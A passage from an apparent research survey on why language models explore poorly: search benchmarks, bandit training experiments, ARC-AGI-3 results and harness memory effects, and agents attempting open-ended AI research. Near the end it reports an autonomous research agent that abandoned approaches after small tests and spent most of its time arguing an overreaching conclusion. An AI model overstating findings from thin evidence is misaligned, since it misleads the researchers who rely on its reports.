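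JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. The program for MaxSatSearch makes half of its guesses at random, then repeatedly changes one variable in the best guess so far. A random guess has a 1/16 chance of satisfying the important condition, so at least one of 24 random guesses will satisfy it about 79% of the time.

The table gives average scores for 48 queries, used either in one run or in four separate runs of 12 where only the best result counts.

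| Agent | Hill, one run | Hill, four runs | Tree, one run | Tree, four runs | MaxSat, one run | MaxSat, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
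| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | | 0.96 | | 0.84 | |

Every model did worse than the simple programs when it used all its queries in one run. In a failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries across the curve and made the other 42 near low hills. Allowing more queries didn't help much, and Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini fell further behind the programs as the number grew.

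The models in the first three rows used minimal reasoning, and newer systems have superseded all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. But more reasoning didn't reliably help. It improved GPT-5 nano's performance on HillSearch but made GPT-5 mini's worse on both HillSearch and TreeSearch.

The table covers only one version of each search, with at least 40 runs per model, but JafariRaviz and colleagues saw the same overall pattern across 50 versions. They designed the traps to penalize early commitment and chose programs that suited the tasks, so a model that does worse than the programs on these tasks might not do worse on a search without traps.

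### Why starting again helps

The gains from splitting the budget are more informative than the low scores, because JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting can't beat the best single run. A single run with 48 queries could query all the points that four runs of 12 queries each would, and find the same best result. This holds in TreeSearch too, because every run starts from the same root, so one run can reach all the points the four runs reached. The single run can also use everything it has learned to choose its later queries.

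The proof concerns the best possible single run, so if splitting helps a particular model, its single runs must be wasting queries. Purely random guessing does exactly as well with 48 guesses in one run as with four runs of 12. A model that gains from splitting is therefore using its later queries less well than it would use the first queries of a fresh attempt, because its own history makes it search worse.

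JafariRaviz and colleagues also worked out when splitting should help. Let q(x) be the probability that a run succeeds with a share x of the budget. Splitting the budget into p runs helps if

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

They assume that the chance of success rises more and more slowly as the budget x grows, as q(x) = c·x^α, with α between 0 and 1. If α = 0.5 and a model succeeds 30% of the time with the whole budget, it succeeds about 21% of the time with half, so at least one of two half-length runs succeeds about 38% of the time. But if a full run succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of two half-length runs succeeds only about 87% of the time. With α = 0.5, splitting the budget in two helps whenever a full run succeeds less than about 83% of the time. This may be why GPT-5 gained so much on TreeSearch but showed no clear gain on MaxSatSearch, where its performance was already close to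 the simple program's.

Restarting wouldn't help a model whose search effort was low throughout, but it would help one whose effort dropped after a strong start, so the improvement after a restart doesn't rule out weak pursuit. It fits the ability-limit explanation better, though, especially given the tendency to copy earlier actions, because a restart removes the record that the model copies.

Summaries also helped, as they had for GPT-4 in 2024. JafariRaviz and colleagues periodically replaced Qwen2.5-7B's history with a summary. With the best number of summaries for each task, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch.

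The summaries added no new results, but they included some analysis that the model would otherwise have had to do itself. The HillSearch summary sorted the past queries by position, listed the unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the search might be stuck near a local peak. A model that improves with this help may have had trouble keeping track of its results, or it may only have needed a suggestion to look in the gaps. Testing the model with just a sorted list of its results would have distinguished these explanations.

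### Finding information and seeing its value

We can't tell from a low total reward whether an agent failed to find good options or failed to use them. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separated these losses by asking how well a perfect planner could do with only the information the agent had found. The exploration gap is the best possible return minus the planner's return, and the exploitation gap is the planner's return minus the agent's.

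They tested this on models from 2024, in grids of rooms and in mazes containing balls worth different amounts. The prompt told the models to explore and gather information about the balls. In the grids, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini lost almost the same amount in the last episode, 0.44 and 0.43 of the maximum. But 0.30 of GPT-4o's loss was due to balls it hadn't found, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini. Most of o1-mini's loss came from exploring, as the prompt had asked, instead of collecting the best balls it knew about.

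Most of the models had an exploration gap at least as large as that of an agent moving at random. On average, GPT-4o saw 54% of the rooms, compared with 69% for the random agent and 88% for o1-mini. Models that scored higher on a test of knowledge and reasoning tended to explore better, as we would expect if limited ability explains the failures to explore.

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) looked for the step at which a model works out what an action could lead to later. They used the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. They call an element's longer-term value its empowerment. "Human", for example, can lead to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one.

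In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, compared with 35 for GPT-4o, 25 for Llama 3.1 70B and 177 for the reasoning model o1. People and o1 favored elements with high empowerment. The other models mostly favored elements they had rarely used, and empowerment had almost no effect on their choices.

Llama 3.1 70B processes its input through 80 layers in sequence. Pan and colleagues found that activity in layer 1 best predicted the model's choices, layer 2 most strongly reflected how rarely it had used an element, and layer 72 most clearly reflected empowerment. They conclude that the model decides too early, before it has processed longer-term value.

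The evidence that the model completes its decision by layer 1 is mixed. A layer whose activity predicts a choice isn't necessarily where the model makes it, and later layers can still change the output. Switching off the unit in layer 72 that best tracked empowerment made the model rely on empowerment even less. That unit must have affected the choice, so the decision wasn't complete by layer 1.

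A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. If a model works out longer-term value only in its late layers, it has few layers left in which to use that value. Written reasoning would help because the model could write the value down and then process it from the first layer onward. That would fit o1's high score, but Pan and colleagues couldn't examine o1's internals to check.

### Acting against beliefs

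Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the last step of the chain on its own. They split the loss from a move into two parts:

Δ = R + I.

The belief-action gap, R, is the value of the best move given the agent's beliefs minus the value of the move it made. I is the extra value the agent could expect if it learned the true state before moving.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the goal is to the right and a 40% chance that it is above. A move toward the goal is worth 1 and any other move is worth 0. Going right has the highest expected value, 0.6. If the agent goes up instead, the expected value is 0.4, so R is 0.2. Knowing where the goal is would guarantee a value of 1, so I is 0.4. The total loss is 0.6, and a third of it comes from the agent acting against its own beliefs.

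GPT-OSS-20B made 3,194 moves on a 9 by 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate its beliefs and worked backward from its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They compared the moves it made after reasoning with those it chose when forced to answer immediately.

| Average loss | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
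|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |

If the results are taken at face value, reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43%, while the model became less certain of its position. So reasoning seemed to help the model act on its beliefs without making them more precise.

Both the fall in R and the rise in I are uncertain. Before the model reasoned, the estimated values predicted only 29% of its moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. After it reasoned, they predicted 45%. Values that fit the model's choices better will make those choices look more consistent, so some of the fall in R may come from the better fit. The rise in I may also be misleading, because although the probes became less accurate at locating the model after it had reasoned, its answers to direct questions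 about its surroundings became slightly less uncertain as it settled on a move.

Other results from the same experiment are easier to interpret. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to choose a move, and found that its preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning in the median case. Before that point, the model often changed its mind for no visible reason. In the decisions where the researchers also asked it about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any answer switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, all six of its answers stayed correct. In three cases that the researchers describe, it correctly reported a wall and walked into it anyway.

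The text the model had just written strongly influenced its choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted the claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and switched 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10% of cases. One wrong sentence about green having the highest score could similarly have determined Gemma's choice.

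The model saw the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to explore. The results show that a model can fail to act on correct information, but the experiment didn't test how well it would recognize that it needed more.

### Missing ability or weak pursuit

A knowing-doing gap, where a model works out the right action but doesn't take it, looks a lot like weak pursuit of the goal. The measure that Everitt and colleagues proposed would count it that way, because it treats any failure to use a demonstrated ability as a lack of goal-directedness.

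*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) provides a good test of this interpretation. It studies fast models that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. In one experiment, a model had to follow an ordered list of rules, such as doing one thing if the first condition held and another if only the second did. The facts it needed were scattered through a record of past events. Li and colleagues tested the model on reading the facts and applying the rules, first separately and then together.

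The commercial model JEV read nearly all the facts correctly. When it received only a list of the facts, it chose the right action every time, but when it received the full record, it did so only 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts to the prompt raised this to 97%, and having ordinary code apply the rules to those answers raised it to 99.6%.

By a rough calculation, JEV would score about 0.77 on a measure like Everitt's, since there were nine possible actions and its separate abilities would support almost perfect performance. JEV lacked the ability to combine two things it could do separately. But it makes little sense to say it was holding back effort, because it answers in a single pass and can't decide to think for longer.

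GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, did better, scoring 93%. Most of its remaining errors came from misreading the record. Giving it back its own answers about the facts didn't help, because they contained the same mistakes. In this test, then, reasoning mostly closed the gap between identifying the facts correctly and acting on them.

In more realistic household tasks, the models' knowledge was less complete than it had seemed. JEV was good at reporting where objects were and which places it had visited, but giving it these facts raised its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Telling it the next subgoal, such as fetching an object or cleaning it, added 16 points. Without help, it identified the right subgoal only two thirds of the time. Many of its errors had looked like failures to act on knowledge because the researchers had first asked about facts that weren't enough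 to determine what it should do next.

Gemma's behavior in the bandit problem is harder to classify. After correct reasoning, 64% of its choices were greedy and only 12% were neither greedy nor what UCB recommended. A model that had only lost track of the evidence would probably make more varied mistakes. Gemma was biased toward the best button it had tried, which one could describe as a preference for immediate reward.

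A learned habit is a more likely source. Repeating what has worked is usually sensible, and the text that models learn from must contain many examples of it. Grams and colleagues also found that small models explored badly even when the prompt told them only to look for new places and didn't mention collecting rewards. A preference for reward doesn't explain this well. A cleaner test would be a bandit problem in which the first ten rounds don't count toward the total reward. A model that preferred immediate reward would have no reason to stick to one button in those rounds, while a model acting from habit would probably stick to one anyway.

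Low effort is an even less convincing explanation for Gemma, because it wrote out the formula and scored every button before choosing.

An outside program can often supply the missing step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the knowing-doing gap as a failure to carry out an algorithm that the model can state correctly, and suggests having an external interpreter run the algorithm. Gemma could have written the UCB program and let a computer press the buttons, which would have corrected its choices without making it any more directed toward the reward.

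## How fast training and better memory remove the deficit

If models under-explore because they lack an ability, the deficit should shrink as their training and memory improve. It shrank quickly on one prominent test, a set of unfamiliar video games, where the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September. Results from training experiments are more mixed, because some kinds of training make models explore less.

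### Training on bandit problems

Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still left their smallest Gemma model with about half of its buttons untried. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, got better results from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models chose among five options for 50 rounds. The prompt listed how often they had tried each option and its average payoff, so they didn't have to keep their own records. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

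- **Imitation:** the model learned from 32,000 of UCB's decisions, each with the calculation written out.
- **Payoff reward:** reinforcement learning rewarded the model with the payoff it received.
- **Quality reward:** the reward was the true average of the chosen option, rescaled so that the best option earned 1 and the worst 0. This removed luck from the signal.
- **Agreement reward:** the model earned 1 for making the same choice as UCB and 0 otherwise, and could reason however it liked.

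The researchers then ran the trained models for 300 rounds, six times as long as in training. The table shows the larger model's results. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent never chose the best option in the second half of the run.

| Agent | Average payoff | Rounds with the best option | Runs that abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
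| Imitation | 1.05 | 81% | 6% |
| Payoff reward | 1.01 | 80% | 5% |
| Quality reward | 1.01 | 81% | 6% |
| Agreement reward | 1.05 | 86% | 9% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0% |
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

Each of the four kinds of training brought the model to about the level of UCB and Thompson sampling, and much of the gain carried over to tasks with a different kind of reward. But the trained models sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best option, which the untrained model never did.

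A higher average can hide runs in which an agent settles on an inferior option. Suppose one agent chooses the best option in 65% of rounds in every run. Another chooses it in 95% of rounds in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it settles on an inferior option and chooses the best one in only 5% of rounds. The second agent averages 86% and is better for many purposes, despite the failed run. Chen and colleagues found that the untrained model's runs clustered around a middling figure, while the trained models chose the best option either almost always or very rarely in a given run.

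These failures were rare, though. Each agent had 64 runs, so 9% is six runs and UCB's 5% is three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained model's zero failures are also little evidence that it performed well, because it chose something other than the best option in more than a third of rounds.

The short training runs may have encouraged greedy choice. Over 50 rounds, the greedy program earned as much as UCB, 0.91 per round, and fell behind only in longer runs. A model that learned from the rewards in 50-round runs therefore stood to gain little by becoming less greedy. Rewarding agreement with UCB doesn't solve this, because UCB itself took the option with the best record in 83% of the first 50 rounds. Chen and colleagues point out that UCB becomes greedier as a run goes on, so a model can earn most of this reward by copying its greedy choices and skipping the exploratory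 ones.

The formula that the agreement-trained model used shows how small the resulting error can be. Early in training, the model wrote UCB's formula correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. By the end it had settled on a different bonus, which appeared in 98% of its reasoning:

UCB's bonus = C · √(log t / n)

The model's bonus = C · √(log(n + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, t is the number of rounds so far, and C is a constant, which was 0.5 for UCB in these experiments. When an agent ignores an option, t rises while n stays the same, so UCB's bonus for that option grows until UCB tries it again. The model's bonus never changes.

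Suppose one option has averaged 0.1 over two tries, and another keeps averaging 0.8. After 50 rounds, UCB scores the neglected option at 0.80 and the favorite at 0.94, so it stays with the favorite. Around round 150, the neglected option's score overtakes the favorite's, and UCB tries it again. The model's formula scores the neglected option at 0.47 in every round, so the model never tries it again, even if the first two tries were just unlucky. A model trained on yes-or-no payoffs learned an even simpler bonus, C divided by √n, which also doesn't grow while an option goes untried.

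A model trained to imitate UCB's calculations only on yes-or-no payoffs, which are never negative, made systematic arithmetic errors when a new task had negative payoffs. It then often ignored the scores it had calculated. The smaller model improved with training on UCB's calculations and with the agreement reward, both of which relied on UCB, but not with the quality reward.

The gains persisted over a longer horizon and mostly persisted with different payoffs, so they look more like a new skill than a corrected belief about one task. The weak-pursuit explanation predicts that the training would also make the models pursue unrelated goals more fully, but Chen and colleagues tested only bandit problems, so their results don't show whether it would.

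### Rewarding agents for discovering their surroundings

A bandit problem lists the agent's options, but in most environments an agent first has to find out what it can do. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Look Before You Leap*, using three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. For each world they listed things that a competent explorer should discover, such as places, important objects and what those objects do. An agent's coverage is the share of this list that it finds.

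The researchers gave each model up to 100 steps with no task and told it to explore freely. Each model then summarized what it had learned. The researchers gave each summary to a second agent, always Qwen3-4B, which had to complete a task in the same world.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in the second agent's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
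| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks made both Qwen models explore less. On average, the trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after 7 to 12 of the 100 available steps. It had probably learned to finish quickly, which may also explain why the stronger agents that Zheng and colleagues observed stopped early.

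Ye and colleagues then combined two kinds of practice. In five of every six training runs, the model had a task and earned a reward for completing it. In the sixth, it had no task and earned a reward based on its coverage. The next table shows average success rates on tasks in the three worlds, with and without a chance to explore first.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
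|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration practice added about three points to the success rate even when the model went straight to its task. Exploring first added about two more, but didn't help the models trained only on tasks. Behavior in failed attempts changed more. The rate of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20%. The model with both kinds of training also coped better when the researchers moved objects in the household, changed the conditions for using them and added distracting items.

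This method requires someone to list in advance what is worth discovering, which is feasible in a simulated house but much harder in a new area of research. Agents also get the coverage reward for a discovery whether or not it turns out to be useful, much like the bonus that Schmied and colleagues gave for each new button. And the preliminary exploration did not count against a limited budget, so the agents never had to decide how much of one to use for exploring, which is the hardest part of a bandit problem.

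Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, covered nearly 90% of the list without any of the special training. Anthropic's training had already given it most of the ability that the small models lacked, at least when the prompt asked for exploration.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence of how quickly the strongest models have improved. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, released this set of 135 games in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and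 the first level is easy.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So each game can be solved by some people, but most people can't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

The score for each level compares the model's number of actions, a, with the number h that a typical successful person needed:

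S = (h / a)²

A model scores 1 if it needs as many actions as the person, 0.25 if it needs twice as many, and 0.01 if it needs ten times as many. Using fewer actions than the person earns only a small bonus. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model on any level where it has used five times as many actions as the median person.

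Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 6.7%. A score of a few percent can therefore come entirely from the introductory levels.

All four leading models that ARC Prize tested in March scored below 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The table shows how scores have changed since then. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and how it acts. ARC Prize has used two, and most of the later scores come from its *Results*, which doesn't specify which harness was used.

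| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models | Under 1% | Standard |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, with a new prompt |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's memory features |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not specified |
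| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not specified |

Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher with more reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was only time to test it at its "high" setting, which is below the maximum.

### Why the earlier models failed

The models that failed in early 2026 often took many actions but drew the wrong conclusions from them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

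The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another poured the paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Misleading names had a similar effect in the bandit problems.

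Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, but the model stuck with its theory and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on one theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any. Only Opus 4.7's weakness looks like GPT-4's early commitment with its five buttons.

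Claude Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in some ways. It finished the first level of one game in 24 actions, compared with 136 for the older model (ARC Prize thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). But on the fourth level of another game, it used about 490 actions as it cycled through five contradictory theories, with long runs of identical clicks.

### How much of the improvement came from memory

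Some of the confusion came from the harness. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

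OpenAI reran the model on the 25 public games with two standard features of its own software. One kept the model's past reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized conversations that grew too long instead of dropping parts of them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about one sixth as much text.

This is strong evidence for the ability-limit explanation. The model was the same and its goal was still to win, so a weak commitment to the goal can't easily account for the low score. Extra effort can't account for the improvement either, because the model thought less before each action when it could remember its earlier thoughts. OpenAI has an interest in making its model look good, and its harness may have differed in other small ways, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect with GPT-6 Astra.

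ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
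| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the model's score when it had better memory. More reasoning helped a lot without better memory, but never enough to match the scores with it. At the "none" setting, the model should have little private reasoning to retain, so most of the gain there presumably came from keeping a better record of the game. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column mean very little.

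TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, which news reports often compared, come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% less than two months earlier. The memory features added another 36 points at maximum effort. Better memory alone would not have been enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3% on the public games.

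The standard harness also changed during the year. The original prompt mentioned that a model's whole reply would carry over to its next turn, but OpenAI's and Google's models usually replied with only an action and so left themselves no notes. On June 1, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write down what they wanted to keep. It didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000, so some of the earliest scores are probably too low.

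ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April ARC Prize also changed the human standard for each level from the second-best person to the median person, which made high scores easier to get. Astra's runs also cost between $17,000 and $50,000, above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. These differences make the exact size of the improvement uncertain, but they can't explain most of it, because Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with both the new prompt and the easier standard.

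It is also hard to say which company's model was ahead in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through older software that lacked features available to Claude. OpenAI's 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% also come from different sets of games. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current testing policy, so it is unclear which model this favors.

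General memory features are quite different from software designed around a particular game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said it is fair to use settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. In his foundation's paper, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, so they could help an agent in any long task where it has to learn as it goes.

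### Fewer actions than people

When run at maximum effort with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard.

ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Astra seems to have avoided this by learning more from each observation. It wrote compact notes about where objects were, how they interacted and which steps remained. In a separate test where it could run code, it built small programs for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. The people had no notepad or computer, so the code test isn't a fair comparison, but the 96% figure doesn't depend on that test.

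Astra took fewer actions than people but achieved the goal almost every time, so it didn't under-explore. It used a lot of computing, though, and the run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and closed-ended. A single try can therefore show what an action will always do in a given situation. In a bandit problem where one button gives a reward 60% of the time and another 40%, an agent needs about 48 tries of each before the expected gap between their reward rates is twice its standard error. An agent could therefore master every game in ARC-AGI-3 without being able to judge how many tries are enough.

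In the games, the agent can also tell when it has succeeded, because the level ends. A gambler who has found a fairly good slot machine gets no such signal and can't tell whether another machine is better. GPT-4 was in the same situation when it gave up on the best button.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that leading models' training data heavily covered its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, and warns that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles for a model to practice on. Developers have been able to study the 25 public games since March. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of such practice but can't rule it out.

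Cheaper models have improved much less. The next table shows their scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the model sees all the information at once. It also includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
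| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| October 19 | Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Inkling 2 Small did almost as well as Sonnet 5.5 when it was given all the information, but far worse when it had to find the information itself. Evidently, a model that reasons well doesn't necessarily explore well. The harness may explain some of this gap, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that results can come from either the model or the harness. The best of these cheaper models scored about as well in October as the leading models did between June and early July, so their low scores may not last long either.

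In the best models, the deficit seems most likely to persist on noisy problems. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in September but explored poorly in the noisy measurement tasks of *Explore or Confirm?*. Repeating those tasks at maximum instead of minimum reasoning effort, with the size of the measurement error stated in the prompt, would show how much of the deficit remains.

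## How far autonomous research depends on exploration

Failures to explore could slow the growth of AI capabilities by making AI systems worse at AI research. The *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems help build better successors, which can then contribute more to the next round of research. In some projects, AI systems already propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

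Research is a bit like a bandit problem in which each idea is an option and each experiment is a try, but it is harder because nobody lists the options in advance and one try can take days. An agent that improves AI methods has to choose which ideas to test, decide when to drop them, and notice surprising results, because they may suggest new ideas.

An agent that drops ideas too early can discard one that works. Suppose it has six ideas, only one of which works, and a quick test reveals the working idea just 40% of the time. If the agent tests each idea once and drops those that fail, it will discard the working one 60% of the time. Giving each idea up to three tests reduces that to about 22%, but may take 18 tests instead of six.

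### Exploration inside and outside the agent

An agent can explore by deciding for itself to try something different. People or software can also supply the exploration by launching many runs, scoring the results automatically or telling an agent where to look.

Exploration supplied from outside the agent, such as by running many agents on the same problem, can make up for much of a single agent's failure to explore. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a good method, at least one of 20 independent runs will find it 88% of the time. This is only useful if someone can tell which run succeeded, because picking one of the 20 results at random brings the chance back to 10%. The runs also have to differ, since the extra runs add very little if all 20 agents settle on the same first idea.

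Agents tend to settle on the same ideas. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Left to themselves, the agents converged on a few ideas, but when the researchers gave nine agents different, deliberately vague directions, they tried methods from 11 families. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, compared with 23% for the human researchers.

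Splitting a budget into separate runs helped in the search tasks with traps for much the same reason. In each case the whole system explored more, although the agent was no better at exploring.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents do much worse when most of the exploration is up to them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions become unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

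The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was fine, and the agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable, and the researchers said these resembled their own early ideas.

The agents' problems began when they had to decide what to do with those hypotheses. The agent with the persona question planned to explore for up to 42 hours and compare three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests with artificial data. It spent its remaining time, about 110 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the original authors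 called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly, which left them with the least interesting ones. Neither started over, although both could launch helper agents that had no information about the failed attempts. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

After seeing early commitment in their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed early, which counts somewhat against the idea that they simply didn't know the researchers wanted more exploration.

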